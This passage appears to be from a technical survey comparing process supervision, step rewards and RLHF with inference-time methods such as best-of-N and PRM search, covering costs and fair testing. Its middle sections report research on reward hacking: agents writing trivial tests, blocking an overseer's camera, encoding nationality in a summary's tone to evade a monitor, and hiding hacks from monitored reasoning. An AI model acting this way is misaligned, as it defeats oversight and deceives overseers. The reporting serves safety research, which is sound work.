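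Raising λ is a quick correction that works when the cost model already recognises the harm but the developer has given it too little weight. If the cost model misses a kind of harm, the developer needs to collect new labels and retrain it, and raising λ in the meantime would mostly increase refusals of requests that only look dangerous. The developer may do better to block the specific failure with a narrow filter, then use the filtered answers to train the next version of the model.

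## Checking whether step rewards make reasoning more trustworthy

A cost model scores the answer the user sees, but a model can reach an acceptable answer through a faulty argument or a plan nobody would have approved. Supporters of process supervision, which trains models on judgements of individual reasoning steps, expect it to help with this problem.

Stuhlmüller and Byun made the case in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit. They argue that people can trust something with no track record if they understand how it works. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI systems to earn trust in the same way, especially in long-range forecasting, policy and research,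 where outcomes often arrive too late to train on. They also expect capable systems to eventually game any outcome measure, by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is the easiest way to score well.

They weren't sure developers would choose this route, because end-to-end training almost always improves the metric it targets and had already replaced structured systems in image and language processing. One reader objected that anyone maintaining a process-based system would also be tempted to train end to end. The later success of RLVR suggests the worry was justified.

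Lightman and colleagues applied the argument to PRMs. They wrote that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of using outcomes as a stand-in for it. Safer methods sometimes perform worse, a loss known as an alignment tax, but because their PRM picked more right answers than their ORM, they called the tax negative. Their experiments support only part of this. They never trained a policy with the PRM, and they graded the solutions it chose by final answer, which can't show whether the reasoning was sound. The PRM's lead also largely disappeared when Lee and colleagues tested other subjects, so the tax may not be negative there.

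The safety argument contains three claims that need different evidence: step rewards leave fewer hidden errors, they give a model less reason to learn strategies nobody foresaw, and they produce reasoning people can inspect.

### Fewer errors behind correct answers

Uesato and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's word problems for reasoning errors that an answer key can't catch. Besides the error rate on final answers, they measured trace error, the share of correct final answers reached through at least one wrong step. In one example, a model asked how many face masks a man uses in two days got the right number, 12, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

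Annotators compared model solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions for training the PRM. Because this set is small, the PRM started from the weights of a trained ORM.

The policies learned by expert iteration, in which a model generates many attempts, keeps the good ones, learns to imitate them and repeats. The versions differed in what they kept:

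- Final-answer training kept solutions that reached the right answer.
- ORM training kept the highest-scoring of 96 solutions.
- PRM training chose the highest-scoring of 96 candidates for each step.

Some policies had first learned to imitate human-written solutions, while others started with only five worked examples in the prompt. At test time, a reward model or a majority vote selected among 96 solutions.

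| Starting point | Further training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | None | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions | None | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | None | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
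| Human solutions | Final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions | ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

The best ORM-trained and PRM-trained policies performed almost equally well on both measures. Among the policies that used a reward model for selection, the one trained only on final answers had by far the highest trace error. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

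That conclusion needs care, because one policy trained on final answers had a trace error of only 3.7%. It was first trained to imitate human solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process supervision, and an ORM selected its answers. A low trace error therefore did not require labels on the model's own steps. Most of the reduction came from good examples and a learned scorer, and selection by the ORM alone cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%.

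The ORM's help here is surprising because it is trained only on final answers. Yet its step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. The earlier algebra solution suggests why. Its two sound opening steps also begin many successful solutions, so the ORM learns to score them highly. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than computing the answer internally and checking it.

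They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because bad steps in other domains can improve the measured outcome. For example, if manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction, a scorer trained on satisfaction would not learn to penalize manipulation.

The trace-error figures are also rough. Two raters checked about 200 correct answers from each policy. The low end of each range counts only the solutions that both raters faulted, and the high end counts those that at least one faulted. For the policy with the lowest trace error, the raters never faulted the same solution, and at least one faulted about 14. For the policy at 12.4%, both faulted about four, and at least one faulted about 46. The large gap between these two policies is probably real, but the ordering of the policies between 3.4% and 5.5% means very little.

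Sounder reasoning may also make a reward model's confidence more useful. When the system could decline to answer the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, final-answer error on the rest fell to about a fifth for the policy that had imitated human solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM), but only to a third for the policy trained on final answers from five examples.

### Right answers, wrong reasoning, in newer models

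RLVR has greatly raised accuracy since 2022, but it doesn't reliably remove flawed reasoning behind correct answers. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to check correct answers from three language models and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the answers. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rewards for final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%. The trend in that share is more certain than its exact size, because some judge models flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

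Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people sort such solutions by type of error. The most common error was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. In a "miracle step", the correct answer suddenly appears after a muddled derivation. To find out where these answers came from, the researchers made the model answer without writing any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other errors. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers in pretraining.

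They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These rates can't be used to estimate rates in ordinary use, because Mang and colleagues chose problems on which their own small model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning.

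Both groups then changed the reward. Ding and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compares each solution with the average for its problem, so it encourages flawed solutions when most answers are wrong and discourages them as the model improves. If six of eight solutions are wrong, one is flawed and one is sound, the average is −0.63, and the flawed solution becomes more likely. Once five are sound, one is flawed and two are wrong, the average is 0.38, and the flawed solution becomes less likely. This reward lowered the share of flawed solutions and improved accuracy on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA-Diamond.

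Mang and colleagues score the whole solution against a rubric written for that problem. Compared with training on outcomes, this reduced miracle steps by 71%. It also raised the share of 2024 AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and valid reasoning, from 26.7% to 62.6%. So rewarding sound reasoning reduces hidden errors, although neither method needs a separate score for every step.

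A model that judges answers can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons for preferring one answer to another with experts' reasons. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons, though this somewhat understates their performance because valid reasons that the experts didn't list received no credit. In one case, o3-mini picked the right advertisement partly because it was labelled as under 100 characters, without counting them. When the researchers trained their own reward model to match the experts' reasons as well as reach correct verdicts, its match rate rose from 25% to 37%. It also worked better as a reward for RLHF, especially in creative writing.

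### Less reason to learn strategies nobody foresaw

Uesato and colleagues also argue that an assistant rewarded for users' total satisfaction can gain by shifting their preferences towards things that are easier to provide. If training instead rewards each action according to someone's judgement of it, a later change in preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it.

Step scores aren't enough to achieve this, because a step's return usually includes the rewards of later steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that link:

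```
MONA credit for a step  =  its own reward + the overseer's approval
```

The overseer bases approval of each step on an estimate of how useful it will be later, without seeing what it leads to. A model can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as weakening a test now to pass it later.

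"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing valid tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct but trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests.

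In the second, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary agent rarely triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. When a Welsh teacher and an English teacher had the same finances, it wrote a favourable summary for the Welsh teacher and one full of doubts for the English teacher. The MONA agent's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent can without that information.

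The third was a grid on which an agent earns one point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the block going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead pushes one block in front of the camera and then scores twice. Under MONA, the agent gets no credit for blocking the camera from the points that follow, so it did the task as intended. Adding noise to the overseer's approval made the agent less reliable, but letting it plan a few steps ahead could restore good performance without the hack.

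MONA's protection failed when the approval came from outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each attempt and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. Rollout labels are produced in essentially the same way, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude Math-Shepherd's method for that reason, naming it in their references. Progress rewards and PRIME also draw on outcomes, so most of the step rewards that have done well in training lack MONA's protection.

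Human step labels fit better if training optimises each step separately. Uesato and colleagues' PRM-trained policy comes close, since its training treated every step as its own episode. Its final-answer accuracy was only 0.2 points lower than that of the ORM-trained policy. But its PRM began as an ORM, and grade-school arithmetic allows few unforeseen strategies, good or bad.

In harder domains, MONA could greatly reduce performance. AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and leave measuring the trade-off in realistic settings to later work. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. For example, the coding agent could still write a program that just returns the expected outputs.

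### Reasoning that people can inspect

Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind systems made of many small parts, each with a role that people understand. A PRM-trained language model is one large network that writes every step, and much of its computation never appears in the text. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning. The loan summaries, for example, read like ordinary financial assessments but left out the fact that decided the case. A PRM could likewise approve a flawless derivation that had nothing to do with how the model found its answer.

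Written reasoning can still be informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues make a similar case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), but they warn that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile and ask developers to consider how training decisions affect it.

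A model that loses reward for reasoning that looks bad can learn to leave out the incriminating parts and keep misbehaving. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

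It isn't clear how far this applies to a PRM that scores only whether a line of algebra is valid. Nothing in that criterion penalizes an honest admission of cheating, but the PRM rewards text for looking correct, and policies have already learned to exploit that. Using the PRM only to choose among a fixed model's solutions avoids changing how the model writes.

Laboratories' statements in 2026 show concern about this kind of pressure but no common rule about grading reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls monitorability an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Anthropic mistakenly exposed reasoning to the reward calculation during training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos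 Preview and was at least the second such incident. A policy of keeping reasoning out of the reward therefore works only if the training system enforces it.

Rewarding a model's reasoning doesn't have to make it less informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. The reward requires neither labels nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor, including one trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models without this problem. Informative reasoning is a different goal from correct reasoning, because a step is informative only if it led to the answer, whether or not it is correct.

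Leaving the reasoning ungraded won't keep it monitorable indefinitely either. In March 2026, OpenAI described reasoning models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase that control. OpenAI also found that models that predict text better can do more without writing their reasoning down, and it expects models to become harder to monitor as they scale. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

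Only the claim about hidden errors holds roughly as stated, though a good ORM or a rubric can do much of what step labels do. The claim about incentives holds for a stricter training rule than most PRM methods use, and the evidence for it comes from small test environments. Step rewards can make written reasoning more correct, but they don't ensure that it shows how the model reached its answer.

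## Counting the costs and comparing fairly with RLHF

Training a policy is a one-time, upfront cost, while inference-time methods cost money on every question. Which is cheaper depends mostly on how many questions the model will answer before someone changes it.

### What there is to pay for

| Cost | RLHF with PPO | DPO | RLVR | Best-of-N | Search with a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Preferences | Preferences | Answer key or tests | Preferences or answer key | Step labels |
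| Training a scorer | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training the policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Samples per question | 1 | 1 | 1 | N | N at each step |
| Scorer calls per question | 0 | 0 | 0 | N | N at each step |
| Models in memory when serving | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Labels vary widely in price. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers, or about 30 cents a pair. Language models prompted to imitate the workers did 1,000 comparisons for $6. Expert step labels cost far more. Hard2Verify's annotators needed at least 16 minutes a step, which would cost $5.60 even at the crowdworkers' median pay of $21 an hour.

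PPO takes a lot of computing resources to run because it uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that the critic doubles the training computation. GRPO has no critic, and RLVR uses no reward model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it generates no answers during training.

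Memory use follows the same pattern. A weight being trained typically takes about 16 bytes, because the optimiser stores running averages alongside it, while a frozen weight takes 2. If every model has 8 billion weights, PPO needs about 288 GB, not counting memory for the text it processes. GRPO with an answer check needs 144 GB, and serving best-of-N with a reward model needs 32 GB.

### A break-even calculation

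Suppose a trained policy gives answers as good as best-of-N does with the original model, and both use the same reward model. The training run pays for itself after

```
questions = training cost / ( (N − 1) · cost per sample + N · cost per score )
```

If a training run costs $50,000 and each sample costs 0.2 cents, best-of-16 costs 3 cents more per question than a single sample. Leaving out scorer costs, the training run pays for itself after about 1.7 million questions. This break-even point changes a lot under other assumptions.

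| Assumption | Extra cost per question | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16, free scoring | 3.0 cents | 1.7 million |
| Scoring costs 0.05 cents an answer | 3.8 cents | 1.3 million |
| Users also wait 2 seconds longer, valued at 0.5 cents a second | 4.8 cents | 1.0 million |
| Best-of-4 is good enough, free scoring | 0.6 cents | 8.3 million |

A service with a million questions a day would recover the $50,000 in under two days, while one with 10,000 a day would need five and a half months. If the smaller service's requirements change every three months, each new policy is obsolete before it has paid for itself. Best-of-N would need only an updated reward model, which RLHF would need too.

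Inference-time methods have an even greater advantage when preferences differ between users. Training a separate policy for each of 200 customers would cost $10 million at this price, and each customer would have to ask 1.7 million questions to justify the expense. A decoder that combines several reward models can serve all of them by changing the weights on the rewards for each customer.

The $50,000 is only an example. Dubois and colleagues trained most of their models, which had 7 billion weights, in under two hours on eight GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $32. Best-of-16 would cost the same after roughly 1,100 questions at the price above. In their experiments, generating many samples for best-of-N and expert iteration took the most computation.

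### Delay and overhead on real machines

Best-of-N can generate its samples in parallel, but the user still waits for the longest one. If answers are equally likely to have any length from 200 to 1,000 tokens, the average is 600 tokens and the longest of 16 averages about 950. At 50 tokens a second, the average wait rises from 12 seconds for one sample to 19 seconds for 16. If the server can generate only four at a time, the average wait is at least 48 seconds.

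Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, use the delay itself to decide how much to sample. Their system draws one batch and times it, then decides whether to draw another. If the best answer so far has rank u among everything the model might write, a second batch of M answers raises the expected rank by

```
gain = (1 − u) − (1 − u^(M+1)) / (M + 1)
```

Drawing eight more answers gains 0.10 when u is 0.8 but only 0.01 when u is 0.95. Suppose the operator deducts 0.002 for each sample and 0.01 for each second of waiting. With u at 0.8, a second batch of eight is worth drawing if it is expected to take 2 seconds (a total deduction of 0.036) but not if it is expected to take 10 (0.116). A slow first batch predicts a slow second one, so the system doesn't need to monitor the server's load.

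In simulations, this rule matched best-of-N's reward at lower cost. It saved at least as much as rules that ignore delay, and more when delays varied widely. But the simulated system was given the exact expected delay of the second batch, which a real system would have to estimate. The method also assumes that most of the server's other traffic doesn't adapt in the same way.

Step-by-step search also loses time to waiting, because every candidate must finish its step before the PRM can choose among them. Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving*, measured this waiting in beam search with a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and a 7-billion-weight PRM. The median share of run time spent waiting was about 20% to 55%, depending on the problems and the number of candidates.

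The search did make the small model competitive with a much larger one.

| Test | 3 billion weights | 3 billion, with PRM and 8 candidates | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.9% | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| MATH-500 | 60.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 19.5% | 30.4% | 32.7% |

The search saved memory, needing about 20 GB of weights instead of 64 GB, but it probably didn't save computation. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so writing eight candidates takes 8 × 3 = 24 units and scoring them takes 8 × 7 = 56, compared with 32 for one answer of the same length from the large model.

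Letting fast candidates continue before the PRM has chosen reduces waiting but wastes some work. With four candidates per request, the average number active at once rose from about three to six, and the PRM received two to three times as many calls. This speculation sped up the server when it had few requests, but made it slower than ordinary beam search when it had more than eight. Jeong and colleagues recover much of the loss by dropping unpromising candidates early, sharing computation between candidates that begin identically, and scoring steps in larger batches. On MATH, with a 7-billion-parameter policy, their system handled 1.87 times as much work as an earlier speculative system.

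The size of the scorer matters too. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) timed verifiers on a single GPU and found that a 7-billion-parameter PRM added much more delay than light verifiers did, because each intermediate answer required a full pass through the PRM. *Beyond the Frontier* (2026) describes putting the policy and the PRM on separate GPUs so that they don't compete for memory, which means paying for two GPUs.

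All such timings depend on the serving software. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same 8-billion-weight model on the same GPU and prompts produced 24 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time, 654 in fixed batches of 32, and 13,392 with software built for serving. A new method timed on the fastest setup could therefore look 500 times better than an old one timed on the slowest, even if it were no better.

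### Conditions for a fair test

| Condition | Who gains if a study ignores it |
|---|---|
| Same starting model | Whoever has the newer or larger model |
| Same preference data and reward model | Whoever has the better labels |
| Equal KL divergence, or equal total compute | At unequal KL, often the method that moves further; at unequal compute, the method that spends more |
| Tuned settings on both sides | Training, if best-of-N is past its peak; sampling, if the training run failed |
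| Same number of attempts at test time | The side allowed to try repeatedly |
| A judge that did not supply the reward | Whichever side pushes that reward highest |

*RewardBench 2* (2025) treats best-of-N as a way of using more compute at inference, but notes that comparing it with PPO is still valid in some contexts, since researchers can measure the KL divergence of both. However, a comparison at equal KL ignores the compute needed for the extra samples, so it makes best-of-N look better as a product than a comparison at equal compute would.

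Someone choosing what to deploy needs the total:

```
compute per question = training compute / questions served + compute for one reply
```

Leaving out the compute used for training makes training look more efficient than it is. Dividing that compute by only the few hundred questions in a benchmark makes sampling look better by comparison, because a real policy would answer far more questions. A study can avoid both errors by reporting training compute and compute per answer separately, so that readers can calculate the total for their own number of queries.

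How a model will be used can also reverse the ranking. Takakura and colleagues trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness on the assumption that users would receive the best of four answers. These models offered better combinations of the two goals than models trained in the standard way, but only when that selection was applied. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) likewise report in *Compute Aligned Training* that matching training to the test-time procedure substantially increases the gains from extra sampling.

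Researchers should therefore report a score with the procedure that produced it. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) argues that a pass@N score from repeated sampling and one from serial revision are different measurements, and asks researchers to disclose search budgets and verifier versions before they credit a gain to the training method.

### Best-of-N against PPO and DPO

AlpacaFarm, from 2023, is still the best-controlled test with human judges. Every method started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and learned from the same 10,000 comparisons. Best-of-N and PPO both optimised a reward model fitted to those comparisons. Crowdworkers then compared each method's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

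| Method | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Best-of-1,024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |

PPO's lead over best-of-N with human judges is 4.4 points, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, so the lead is probably real but not certain. Dubois and colleagues also report a human win rate of 51% for best-of-16, so the other thousand samples seem not to have raised the win rate. The judges liked longer answers, and both methods produced them. Best-of-16 doubled the average length from 278 characters to 570, and PPO's answers were longer still.

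AlpacaFarm also shows how a judge can pick the wrong winner. Best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training comparisons and the verdicts. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but it was far more consistent, and over-optimisation disappeared from the results. Over-optimisation reappeared when AlpacaFarm used 13 varied simulated judges and added random errors to the training labels.

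*Sample, Don't Search* has come closest since then to matching the two sides. It compares its method with Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter supervised model and the DPO model trained from it. The reward model was trained on the same data used for DPO, both sides get 1,024 samples per question, and responses are scored against benchmark answers instead of by a judge.

Its method, QAlign, revises one answer again and again:

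1. Choose a random position and rewrite everything after it.
2. Score the new version and keep it with probability min(1, exp((new reward − old reward)/β) × old length/new length).
3. Repeat, then take a vote among the versions visited.

At β = 0.5, the method accepts 37% of same-length rewrites that lower the reward by half a point. With more rounds, the distribution of versions converges to the RLHF optimum instead of shifting toward ever higher rewards.

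| Method, 1,024 samples | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Supervised model, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Supervised model, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

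QAlign has the best average, but most of its lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. On the other four tests, QAlign averages 70.9 and DPO 70.7. Best-of-N did badly partly because its performance peaks before 1,024 samples, so tuning N would have narrowed the gap. The comparison also doesn't include DPO with votes weighted by the reward model, which would have given both sides the same scorer at test time.

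The plot of error against computation leaves out DPO's training, which took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. This omission favors DPO less than the size of that number suggests. An 8-billion-weight model uses roughly 16 billion operations per token, so generating 1,024 answers of 500 tokens each to one question takes about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The whole DPO run therefore used about as much computation as answering 2,100 questions this way.

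The safety results in the 2026 comparison by Chittepu and colleagues favour training over inference-time alignment. Safe-RLHF came first overall, and the fine-tuned models as a group outperformed the inference-time methods when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The study didn't match the methods on KL divergence or total compute.

Together, these results suggest that a well-run training method equals or slightly beats selecting among the untrained model's answers on helpfulness, while using far less computation per answer. None of them comes from a frontier model, and only AlpacaFarm relies on human judges.

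### Sampling against RLVR on reasoning

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, ask whether a base model can match its RLVR-trained version without any reward. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and draws from the result. Lowering the sampling temperature instead sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. At α = 2, the second opening is selected 69% of the time with low-temperature sampling, but only 43% of the time with power sampling, because each of its answers is less likely than the first opening's single answer.

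The procedure resembles QAlign's but uses the model's own probabilities instead of a reward. It extends the answer by 192 tokens at a time, and after each extension it makes ten attempts to rewrite from a random earlier position. The RLVR baseline was trained with GRPO on MATH problems. Here are the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics.

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA-Diamond |
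|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

More than three-quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH-500 came from the lower temperature alone, so the untuned base model is a poor baseline. GRPO stayed ahead in the subject it was trained on. Its worse result on programming is weak evidence about RLVR, since a developer who cared about programming would have trained the model on it.

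Some of the paper's largest wins are over a training run that had plainly gone wrong. On Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO barely changed the MATH-500 score (from 40.0% to 40.6%) and lowered HumanEval from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling's 73.2% on HumanEval is an impressive gain over the base model, but it isn't evidence that power sampling beats a working RLVR run.

Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, while the GRPO-trained model answered each question once. A vote among nine of that model's answers would have used about as much computation as power sampling. One pass of GRPO training through 7,500 problems, with 16 answers each, generates 120,000 answers. Power sampling's extra tokens would equal the tokens in those answers after about 15,000 questions, not counting the computation for GRPO's weight updates.

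In *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the base model use a wider range of sampling and search methods. They first ran a 7-billion-weight Qwen model with the same 24 sampling settings before and after RLVR, and counted the settings at which the base model matched or beat the trained model on MATH-500.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
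| Settings where the base model caught up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The number of samples the base model needed to match the trained model grew roughly as the 0.6th power of the trained model's sample count on MATH-500, and in direct proportion to it on GPQA and an instruction-following test. Sun and colleagues conclude that, under the training recipe they studied, much of RLVR's gain is in efficiency, because the trained model more readily produces solutions that the base model could already reach by searching. They note that longer training might add new abilities.

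But these are pass@N scores, and a user without the answer key has to pick one answer. A verifier will sometimes pick wrongly, so these scores are an upper bound on what sampling with a verifier could achieve.

No sound study yet seems to have compared a base model guided by a learned verifier with the same model after RLVR training, while keeping total compute equal, tuning both, and giving both the same verifier. There also seems to be no sound comparison of safety methods that measures both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

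### How current products combine the methods

Developers of commercial models train first and then use extra computation on hard questions. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes a model that uses parallel thinking and reinforcement learning to test several hypotheses at once. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* adds that the reinforcement learning helps the model use these parallel paths productively. Training for best-of-N follows the same idea, although Google's description of generating, revising and combining ideas could fit a vote, a learned verifier or a model judging its own drafts.

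Modes such as Google's Deep Think show the trade-off between quality and delay. According to Willison, in *Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Google first offered the mode only to subscribers paying $250 a month. A related version that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took hours per problem, while the faster public version reached bronze level in Google's own tests.

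OpenAI's "Pro" models follow a similar pattern, judging by resellers' descriptions. OpenRouter lists GPT-6 Astra Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra with a different reasoning setting. WaveSpeedAI says the earlier GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, uses parallel computation and costs $180 per million output tokens, six times the standard price. A buyer could test whether the higher price is worth paying by comparing one Pro answer with a vote among six standard ones.

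Published scores rarely allow such a check. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports a score of 84.6% for that system on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in its ordinary thinking mode. The two differ in model version as well as computation, so the gap doesn't measure how much parallel thinking contributes.

### The methods side by side

Voting and search have nearly opposite weaknesses, as *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) points out: voting can't steer the model, while search may discard useful variety.

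| Method | What it needs | Reported gain | Running cost | Characteristic failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons, reward model, training run | Human win rate from 44% to 55% (Dubois and colleagues) | One answer | Over-optimisation of the reward model | Stable preferences, heavy traffic |
| DPO | Comparisons, training run | Equal to PPO with simulated judges (Dubois and colleagues) | One answer | Learns only from a fixed set of comparisons | The same, with a simpler training run |
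| RLVR | Tasks with an automatic check, training run | AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | One answer, often long | Right answers through wrong reasoning | Mathematics and code |
| Training with step rewards | Step scorer, outcome check, training run | 41.0% against 36.9% for outcomes alone (Cui and colleagues) | One answer | Padding, empty or irrelevant steps | Long tasks where success is rare |
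| Best-of-N | Reward model | Human win rate from 44% to 51% (Dubois and colleagues) | N answers, N scores | Picks an overrated answer; can't find one the model never writes | Light traffic, changing requirements |
| Majority voting | Final answers that can be matched | 62.3% against 53.5% for best-of-N (*Sample, Don't Search*) | N answers | A common wrong answer wins | Short answers, no trusted scorer |
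| Search with a PRM | Step scorer | MATH-500 from 60.6% to 76.2% (Jeong and colleagues) | Many steps and scores, with waiting | One misjudged step ends a good attempt | Small models, few users at once |
| Reward-guided decoding | Scorer for unfinished text, usually access to token probabilities | Near-tie with DPO (Xu and colleagues) | Usually one answer, with scoring as it is written | Misjudges unfinished text | Preferences that differ by user |
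| Limits on harm at inference | Reward model and cost model | Answers within the harm budget from 29.5% to 91% (Ji and colleagues) | About 65 times as long per answer in that test | Misses harm the cost model doesn't recognise | Quick corrections to a hosted model |
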